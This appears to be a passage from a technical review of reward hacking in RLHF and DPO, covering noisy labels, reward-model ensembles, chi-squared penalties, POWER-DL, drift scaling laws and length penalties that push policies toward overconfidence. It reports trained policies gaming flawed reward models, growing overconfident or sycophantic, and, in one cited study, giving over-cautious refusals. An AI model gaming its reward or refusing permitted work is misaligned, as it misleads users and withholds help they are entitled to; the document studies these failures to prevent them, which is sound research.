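Validation loss and accuracy at predicting preferences are poor guides to the best beta. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between either measure and win rate under DPO. The judge of the sampled answers should also be checked for length bias. In *BA-DPO*, the judge ranked the 8-billion-parameter policies in exact order of answer length, so its scores could not show whether a policy's answers were worse or only shorter. If the model will answer factual questions, the sweep should also include a count of confident errors. If the scores of two betas differ by less than the evaluation's error,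 the larger beta is safer because it leaves less room for changes that the evaluation doesn't measure.

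## Preventing reward hacking when the labels are noisy

Random label errors do the most damage where there are few comparisons. When annotators have compared two kinds of answer many times, the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. With only one comparison, a single flip can make a reward model overrate a bad answer, and a policy trained to raise that reward will produce more answers like it.

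Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse a case with three possible answers, in which the data compare a good answer with a very bad one only once. Their rewards differ by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the bad answer wins 27% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake. Flipping 25% of labels at random raises that chance to 38%. With 100 comparisons instead of one, the bad answer would win a majority less than 1% of the time, even with the flips. For a simple class of policies, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that if the bad answer wins the single comparison, DPO, IPO and SimPO fall more than 0.15 short of the best policy's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every value of beta.

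Reward errors of a constant size would only slow improvement in true quality. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Picking the best of $n$ answers by the learned reward then improves true quality 71% as much as picking by true quality, and the improvement keeps growing with $n$. True quality is more likely to fall if the errors grow as the policy drifts.

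Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that a reward model was less reliable on answers its training data did not support. They called an answer "supported" if it contained only tokens that the training data made possible at that point in the text. The reward model agreed with a stronger model, which stood in for human judgement, 75.9% of the time on pairs of supported answers and 58.1% of the time on unsupported answers. The policy wrote more unsupported answers as training went on.

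### An ensemble with a small KL penalty

Coste and colleagues provide the clearest early example of two fixes reinforcing each other under label noise. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the true preferences on 46,000 prompts, then mislabelled 25% of the resulting pairs. They trained five small reward models on these labels and used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, either through best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt or through PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

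Under PPO, taking the lowest of the five scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and neither did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Adding a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing true reward. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, at 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

How much the ensemble and the penalty reinforce each other depends on beta, the size of the penalty. At small values of beta, both cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores clearly beat a single reward model. Across all values, Coste and colleagues claim only that both methods matched or beat it. The ensemble adds little when the penalty is large, because the policy then stays so close to its starting point that few exploits are left to block.

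Averaging the five scores was less reliable. In best-of-n sampling, it avoided overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Under PPO with noisy labels, averaging worked best with a KL penalty of 0.1, ten times the best value for the other methods. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters), the policy trained on the average score beat policies trained on single reward models in only 50.8% of comparisons, compared with 59.0% for the policy trained with a penalty for disagreement.

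Ensembles clearly help when labels are noisy, but the evidence that they help more than with clean labels is weak. In best-of-n sampling, their largest gain in true reward rose from about 30% with clean labels to about 75% with noisy ones, but a percentage gain also grows when the baseline gets worse. The disagreement penalty's win rate against single reward models rose only from 57.2% with clean labels to 58.2% with noisy ones in best-of-n sampling. Under PPO it rose from 60.2% to 63.0%, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

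The benefit also persisted when 35% of labels were flipped, and performance stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Four or five reward models were enough. The main PPO results average three training runs, but most of the other PPO experiments used only one.

Choosing a single reward model by its validation loss can't replace the ensemble. In these experiments, the reward model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

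### Why a shared bias gets through

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. Suppose five reward models score three answers, and the disagreement penalty has a weight of 0.5:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
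| Padded, overrated by all | 1.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.09 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, while the two cautious scores rank the good one higher. All three scores rank the padded answer first.

An ensemble helps with flipped labels even though Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same flips. Random flips follow no rule that all five models could learn, and how far each flip distorts a model's scores for other answers depends on the model's initialisation and the order of its data. The measurements fit this explanation, because the five models disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. During PPO, their disagreement then grew about 2.5-fold if the policy maximised their mean score, but by only about 20% if the objective also penalised disagreement.

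A preference for length is such a rule. Dai and colleagues warn that all the members of an ensemble can make the same errors on unfamiliar answers. They cite *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023).

Coste and colleagues did not test labels that favoured long answers, but their policies wrote very long, repetitive answers when overoptimized against a single reward model. Sample answers from policies trained against ensembles were better, so at least part of the bias towards length must have differed between reward models. One ensemble-trained policy still placed Seattle's main airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

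### A stronger penalty on drift in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to replace with an ensemble, so protection against reward hacking has to come from the loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak to provide this and add the chi-squared divergence as a second measure of drift. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's answers, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

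The difference matters most for answers that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the policy gives an answer 1% of the time and the reference model gives it once in a million times. The ratio is 10,000, so this answer adds 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to the average ratio.

Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties gives chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Apart from a clipping step, the loss is

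$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = \ell\big(\beta\,[\phi(\rho(y_w)) - \phi(\rho(y_l))]\big), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log \rho$$

DPO uses $\log\rho$ alone. Suppose beta is 0.1 and a typical answer keeps its original probability. An answer with a reward one unit higher then becomes about 22,000 times as likely under DPO's optimum, but only 8.8 times as likely under χPO's.

The next table applies this to the ice pair, which has a wrong label. It gives the upward push on the log-probability of the long, wrong answer, with the short, correct answer's log-ratio fixed at 2.

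| Log-ratio of the long answer | Push under DPO | Push under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.00001 |

χPO pushes harder at first, then almost stops. It doesn't detect the wrong label, but it limits how far that label can move the policy. The limit applies to the whole answer, so a 400-token answer reaches it after a tenth of the change per token that a 40-token answer needs. That restrains drift in long answers without removing a learned preference for them.

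Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against another policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Guarantees for methods without this kind of caution typically depend on how well the data cover *every* candidate policy, including bad ones. The χPO proof assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. When other models wrote them, as in many public datasets, χPO can fail on Rashidinejad and Tian's three-answer example too.

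Their experiments show the same divide between existing pairs and pairs sampled from the starting model. They trained Llama and Mistral models on two sets of prompts, once with each kind of pair. With existing pairs, χPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.0 to 9.4 points below DPO's in all four comparisons. With sampled pairs, it ranged from 1.8 points below DPO's to 2.4 above. χPO is therefore a risky choice for a dataset collected from other models.

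### Corrupted labels and privacy noise

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two kinds of bad label. The first is deliberate privacy noise. A program flips each label with a known probability $\varepsilon$ before it is stored, so that no single record reveals an annotator's choice. The second is corruption, in which an unknown process sets a share $\delta$ of the labels by any rule.

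Square-χPO keeps χPO's margin, here $m_\chi$, but replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Square-}\chi\text{PO}} = \big(2\sigma(m_\chi) - 1 - c\,z\big)^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, the margin is the first answer's score minus the second's, and $z$ is 1 if the stored label favours the first answer and −1 otherwise. Flipping labels for privacy shrinks the average of $z$ by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and multiplying by $c$, the same factor as in robust DPO, restores it. Without privacy noise, the loss on one pair can't exceed 4, whereas a mislabelled pair that the model ranks confidently can add any amount to DPO's loss.

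#### Why the order matters

Zhou and colleagues prove upper limits on the shortfall from a given comparison policy, using $M$ comparisons and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies. Leaving out constants and a factor for data coverage, they are

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{M}} + \sqrt{\delta} \quad\text{(corruption first)}, \qquad c\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{M}} + \sqrt{c\,\delta} \quad\text{(privacy noise first)}$$

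The extra $c$ depends on whether corruption happens before or after the privacy flips. Let $\mu$ be the average clean label and $b$ the average corrupted one. If corruption happens before the flips, the flips shrink both averages and multiplying by $c$ restores both, which gives $(1-\delta)\mu + \delta b$. If corruption happens after the flips, only the clean part has shrunk, so multiplying by $c$ inflates the corrupted part and gives $(1-\delta)\mu + \delta c\,b$. With a flip rate of 38% and 10% corruption, the error in the average can reach 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

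These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second order is always worse, although Zhou and colleagues believe the difference is real. More data shrinks the first term in each bound but leaves the corruption term unchanged.

The definition of corruption used for Square-χPO also covers some length-biased labels, such as those in Afzali and colleagues' mixture, where a share of the labels records only which answer is longer. For such labels, Square-χPO's guarantee limits the harm from the bias but does not remove it.

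Square-χPO's theory compares well with that of robust DPO. Under random flips, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for robust DPO with simple linear models falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times the data, compared with four times for Square-χPO's bound, which falls with the square root.

The experimental evidence is limited. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on part of a set of 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, with a 38% privacy flip rate and 10% corruption. The table gives win rates against the starting model, averaged over five seeds.

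| Order | χPO | Square-χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption first | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Privacy noise first | 59.8% | 60.0% |

Both methods did worse when privacy noise came first, as the theory suggests. But the order also changed how many labels ended up wrong, because corruption always made a label wrong and later privacy flips could correct it by chance. About 40% of labels were wrong with corruption first, and 44% with privacy noise first. Square-χPO's lead of 2.8 points in the first row is about one standard error, if the printed deviations are fractions and not percentage points. The experiment has no DPO baseline and no runs with clean labels, so it can't show how protections against drift and noise interact.

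### Combining three protections in POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways in which chance errors mislead training when an answer is rarely compared. A poor answer can win, so the policy learns to produce it, or a good answer can lose, so the policy stops doing something it already did well. Their method, POWER-DL, protects against each error separately and also uses inverse-length weights.

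To protect against poor answers that win by luck, they train the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. With the inverse-length weights, this simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = \ell\!\left(\beta\!\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)+1}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi(y_l|x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

The first part resembles SimPO without its fixed margin. The last part is a supervised term of weight $\eta$, which keeps the probability of chosen answers from falling. The two added 1s slightly oppose a length penalty, because they strengthen the push toward the chosen answer when it is the longer one. With a beta of 10, they shift the margin by 0.05 for answers of 100 and 200 tokens, but by 0.75 for the ice pair, whose answers have 10 and 40 tokens.

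To protect good answers that lose by luck, POWER-DL lets the labels change during training. Each pair has a soft label $s$, which starts at 1 and moves towards the policy's own prediction:

$$s \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,s + \kappa\,\sigma(m)$$

The loss weights the recorded label by $s$ and the reversed label by $1-s$, so this is label smoothing with a rate that varies by pair and over time. Suppose the policy gives a label a probability of 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 0.1. If the prediction stays the same, the push towards the label starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.24 after ten updates. But when a pair resembles many others, training on those others moves the prediction towards the pair's label before the label has softened much.

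Softening labels with the policy's predictions could backfire when the labels are length-biased. If the policy has already learned to favour long answers, its predictions will soften the labels on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

The published pseudocode also omits beta from the prediction used in this update. If the code does the same, a difference of 0.2 in average log-probability with a beta of 10 would pull the label towards 0.55 instead of 0.88. The update would then be closer to label smoothing that steadily increases than to the method in the theory.

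#### Whether the parts help separately

The updated labels are the only part with a full ablation. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with SimPO for comparison.

| Model and prompts | Source of the answers | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL | Effect of updated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Existing data | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% | +2.0 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Existing data | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | +3.3 |
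| Llama, HelpSteer2 | Starting model | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% | +3.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Starting model | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% | +2.0 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Existing data | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.8% | +0.1 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | Existing data | 16.1% | 17.1% | 20.3% | +3.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Starting model | 38.3% | 39.2% | 42.3% | +3.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | Starting model | 36.2% | 38.1% | 42.6% | +4.4 |

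Updated labels helped in all eight settings, by 2.7 points on average. Any single gain could be due to chance, but gains in all eight settings are unlikely to be. Adding ordinary label smoothing to DPO in the same settings helped in four and hurt in four, with an average loss of 1.3 points. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Rashidinejad and Tian did not try updated labels with DPO or ordinary label smoothing with POWER.

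The case for the supervised term is weaker. Rashidinejad and Tian say that removing it hurts, but they varied its weight in only one setting and describe the results there as robust to that choice. Adding a similar term to DPO lowered the win rate in seven of the eight settings. The term may matter more for other abilities, such as mathematics. On HelpSteer2's existing pairs, SimPO cut the Llama model's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 37.1% to 23.4%, while POWER lowered it only to 35.3%. The supervised term is the most obvious reason for the gap, though POWER and SimPO differ in other ways.

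The inverse-length weights have no ablation at all. Testing them would take a run of the same loss with equal weights.

For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, the paper reports identical scores for POWER-DL and ROPO on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. These scores include the seven-point gain in mathematics that the paper highlights. A copying error seems likely, and the scores need correcting before anyone relies on them.

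Rashidinejad and Tian also analyze the parts separately. They show that POWER solves the three-answer example on which DPO fails but does not protect a good starting model from an unlucky loss. A second analysis covers only the updated labels. They added no label errors to their data, so POWER-DL's performance at a known noise level is untested.

### How much drift the data can support

All these methods need a setting for how far the policy may drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, derive how that amount should depend on the number of comparisons. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, trained on $M$ comparisons, can improve the true reward by at most

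$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first comes from a standard inequality, $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing the right side over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. On average, it can't do better than the best of the relevant answers, and the expected maximum of $k$ normal variables grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$.

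Useful drift therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many allows about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, whatever $p$ is. Filtering out half the data reduces the useful drift by about 0.7 nats.

Random noise doesn't change the form of this law, but it lowers a constant in the achievable gain. Chowdhury and colleagues give a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for the extra data that robust DPO needs at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$. As a rough guide, this makes a comparison at a 25% flip rate worth a quarter of a clean one, which would lower the useful drift by 1.4 nats. At 40%, the useful drift would fall by 3.2 nats. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels, even with 12,500 answers per prompt (about 8.4 nats), and added noise partly to make it easier to observe.

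To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on subsets of 600 or more pairs, then measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger reward models. When noise changed 33.6% of the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest model.

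These fits describe the height of the peak. The rule for how far to drift comes from the theory, which predicts that drifting past the limit brings no benefit but does no harm. In practice, the harm comes from errors in real reward models, which the bound does not describe.

The absolute numbers don't apply to a trained policy either. The best DPO run in Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison had a KL divergence of 55 nats, which by this rule would require at least $10^{23}$ comparisons. Best-of-n sampling only changes which answer is selected, whereas training also alters many token probabilities that have no bearing on quality. A practitioner can still use the rule to adjust an existing setting. For example, if a policy did best at 50 nats with 10,000 comparisons, collecting 100,000 comparisons does not justify allowing 500 nats.

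## Length penalties that shift the policy to another flaw

A length penalty changes only how the reward treats length. If the reward model also overrates something else, such as a confident tone, the policy can still use that flaw to raise its reward when extra words no longer do so. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this outcome, in which removing one bias moves the policy towards another without improving true quality.

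### A shorter and more overconfident model

The paper's main experiment used GRPO, a group-based form of reinforcement learning, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps with a beta of 0.02. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens. The researchers ran four seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8.

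They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. In the table below, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

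| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

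The penalty worked as intended, and neither answer length nor MMLU revealed a problem, but on open questions the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Recalibrating the stated probabilities would not fully fix this, because AUROC depends only on their order.

In runs with the same prompts, reward model and number of steps but no penalty, confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed within 0.01 of their starting values. These runs separate the effect of the penalty from that of reinforcement learning, which was a possible cause because preliminary work from 2024 had linked RLHF to more assertive answers.

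Those runs still put some pressure on length, though, because the researchers capped every training answer at 256 tokens. The model's answers already averaged 192 tokens, so they had little room to grow. The comparison therefore can't show how the model would have scored if it had been free to write much longer answers.

#### How much of the change is confidence

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 without a length penalty to 0.43 at the highest setting. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, although the paper describes the result as a shift from length to confidence.

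The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. At the highest setting, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. This is much wider than sampling 1,000 questions would produce, so the four runs must have differed widely. A standard deviation of about 0.12 between seeds would produce this interval. Some runs probably lost much more than 15 points and others very little. At the middle setting, the changes in confidence and accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

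There is good evidence that this reward model gives higher scores to confident wording. *One Bias After Another* tested it, along with four others, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer. This made the reward model score the correct answer above a wrong one 27 percentage points less often. On multiple-choice school mathematics, it scored the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The hedge also adds tokens, so a policy that drops it gets both a higher score from the reward model and a smaller length penalty.

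The experimenters did not check whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the trained policies' behaviour. They propose testing this directly by regressing the reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed. Another audit of the same reward model found that it favours made-up supporting details, so the policy could also have moved towards other flaws.

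It is also unclear why accuracy fell. A TriviaQA answer and a probability take only a few words, so the model did not lack space. The researchers did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy even if the model had forgotten nothing. Missing answers may explain a small mismatch in the table, which gives a calibration error of 0.41 but a gap of 0.43 between average confidence and accuracy. As usually computed, the error can't be smaller than the gap if both cover the same answers. This mismatch is far too small to account for a loss of 15 points.

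Refusals are worth counting because they appeared in an earlier test of the same kind of penalty. Miao and colleagues (2025), whose results *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises, applied the penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters during PPO training. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure refusals in a run without the penalty, so the refusals may have occurred without it too.

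### Two correlated features

A small calculation shows how a penalty on length can raise confidence even if the reward for confidence never changes. Describe each answer by two numbers, its length and its confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is the weighted sum $w^\top y$. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference density by $e^{w^\top y/\beta}$, so its density is proportional to

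$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\, y^\top \Sigma^{-1} y + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, w^\top y\Big)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance, whose average has moved by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation of −0.4 means that longer answers tend to sound less confident. This is plausible because language models often add qualifications and alternatives when they are unsure. With a beta of 1 and weights of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, length moves by $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ and confidence by $-0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1$. The table shows how these shifts change with the weights.

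| Reward | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Length reward removed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Penalty tuned to keep length constant | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Penalty twice as strong as needed to remove the length reward | −1 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Confidence reward removed | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
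| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original reward, the push towards long answers held confidence down. Removing that push makes the shift in confidence five times as large, and even a penalty tuned to keep the average length unchanged makes it four times as large. Likewise, correcting only the confidence bias makes answers longer.

Removing the length reward could also lower accuracy. If the example included accuracy as a third feature, with a correlation of 0.3 with length and none with confidence, average accuracy would fall by 0.3 standard deviations, whatever weight the reward gave to accuracy itself. The policy would lose some real quality that had come with the extra words.

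As with length bias on its own, raising beta shrinks all these shifts by the same factor without changing their direction.

Real features are not normally distributed, and their correlations can change as the policy moves. Even the sign of a correlation may be hard to establish. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. By the formula, a length penalty should then increase flattery. But other work from 2026 found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic. This suggests a positive correlation, in which case the penalty should reduce flattery. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often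 the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

### Reward models that already penalise length

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove length bias from the training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

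| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred | Long correct solution preferred | Long, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older reward model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but strongly preferred the correct one when it was padded. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. Allen AI's model dropped 25 points, to only slightly above chance.

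The paper attributes the reversal to data curated against verbosity, but it doesn't compare reward models trained with and without the curation. The rewriting might also have introduced mistakes into some of the longer solutions, which a good reward model should penalise. That could explain part of the drop in the newer models, but it is unlikely to explain 25 points unless the rewrites often contained mistakes.

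The Llama-based Skywork model in the last row is the one from the GRPO experiment. It gives long mathematics solutions lower scores, but among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, its scores rise slightly with length (a correlation of 0.13). A per-token penalty would therefore correct its bias on chat prompts but worsen its bias against long solutions in mathematics. R-DPO can similarly reverse a policy's preference when its penalty is too strong. Before adding any penalty, it is worth checking whether the reward model scores longer responses higher or lower on each kind of prompt in the training set.

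### Removing a direction inside the reward model

The last column of the table comes from a correction that works inside the reward model and needs no retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long vector of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged this vector over long correct solutions and over short ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. The result, $p$, is a direction that stands for length. They then removed it from every vector:

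$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum $v^\top h$, the new score equals the old one minus $(v^\top p)(p^\top h)$. The factor $v^\top p$ is positive if the reward model rewards length and negative if it penalizes length, so the correction has the right sign in both cases, whereas a fixed per-token length penalty can only lower the score. If a long answer has $p^\top h = 4$, the correction lowers its score by 2 when the factor is 0.5 and raises it by 1.2 when the factor is −0.3.

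The correction improved the four newer reward models' results on long solutions by 2 to 19 points, although the 2-point gain for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. Their results on short solutions changed by less than a point. The correction helped less with answer selection. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the older reward model. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate for four reward models and lowered it for Allen AI's, whose corrected selections won only 46.2% of comparisons with its uncorrected ones.

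#### Biases that resist removal

Hedging a correct answer had reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five reward models, and the same method brought that reduction close to zero. It also partly removed a preference for answers in a particular position.

The test for sycophancy added a suggested answer to questions that the reward models could answer correctly without help. When the suggestion was wrong, the models accepted it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement usually reduced helpful agreement too. On a set of reasoning tasks, Skywork's Qwen 8B model accepted 16.0% of wrong suggestions after the correction, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it also accepted fewer correct suggestions, 16.8% compared with 57.0% before. In mathematics, Allen AI's model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the correction, at 88.7%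 compared with 75.6% before. Both kinds of agreement seem to share one direction, so no linear correction can keep the useful kind and remove the other.

The paper also lists sensitivity to writing style as resistant. The correlation between reward scores and how typical a text was of a particular language model averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37. The evidence that this sensitivity can't be removed is weaker. A simple classifier could detect style from the reward model's internal vectors with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction cut that to 0.53 to 0.62. Removal worked no better for length, where the AUROC afterward was 0.51 to 0.77.

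#### Using two removals together

The result on hedging suggests combining a length penalty with removal of the hedging direction from the reward model. Removing that direction should shrink the weight on confidence, which drew the policy towards overconfidence in the two-feature example. Nobody has yet reported training a policy this way, and *One Bias After Another* does not examine what policies learn from the corrected reward models.

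Removing several directions also shrinks the differences between scores. In Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removing length, position and hedging together reduced the average gap between good and bad answers on a general benchmark from 10.7 to 5.5. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling beta. In PPO without reward rescaling, a practitioner who made this correction but kept the old beta would therefore limit drift almost twice as strongly, and might credit the correction with an improvement that came from the tighter limit. GRPO is less sensitive because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers.

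### Penalties in repeated DPO and in step-by-step scoring

A penalty can also reduce length bias too little, as *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* found in repeated rounds of DPO. Each round creates new preference pairs from the policy's latest answers, so a judge biased toward long answers can reintroduce the bias each time.

A model that writes shorter answers may still prefer longer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results from Park and colleagues' R-DPO models, which wrote shorter answers than plain DPO models. But in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on answers sampled from the trained policies.

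Step-by-step reward models have their own length bias. They score each step of a mathematical solution, and the lowest step score usually becomes the score for the whole solution. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, by duplicating them or having a language model reword them, and the scores went up. They then compared several corrections by having the reward model choose among 16 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks and the average length of the chosen solutions, for three models that wrote the solutions.

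| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9%, 440 tokens | 48.2%, 445 tokens | 44.8%, 350 tokens |
| Length penalty | 58.2%, 398 tokens | 48.4%, 381 tokens | 44.7%, 328 tokens |
| Method of *Loose lips sink ships* | 59.2%, 369 tokens | 46.3%, 391 tokens | 43.9%, 320 tokens |
| Uniform averaging | 55.4%, 467 tokens | 44.8%, 487 tokens | 41.4%, 385 tokens |
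| CoLD | 61.5%, 258 tokens | 49.3%, 308 tokens | 45.9%, 276 tokens |

The plain penalty shortened the chosen solutions by 6% to 14% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Uniform averaging, which estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it, made the choices longer and less accurate. CoLD, which did best on both length and accuracy, combines a length penalty with a second model that learns to predict the part of the score due to wordiness. It trains that model so that its output varies with length while the main score does not.

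These results are encouraging for simple penalties, but choosing among 16 solutions gives little opportunity for a shift to another flaw. Such selection corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats and doesn't change the solutions themselves. A policy trained for hundreds of steps can learn to write answers unlike any of the 16 samples. Correct answers to mathematics problems are also easy to recognise, so the experiment is weak evidence about the open-ended questions on which the GRPO models got worse.

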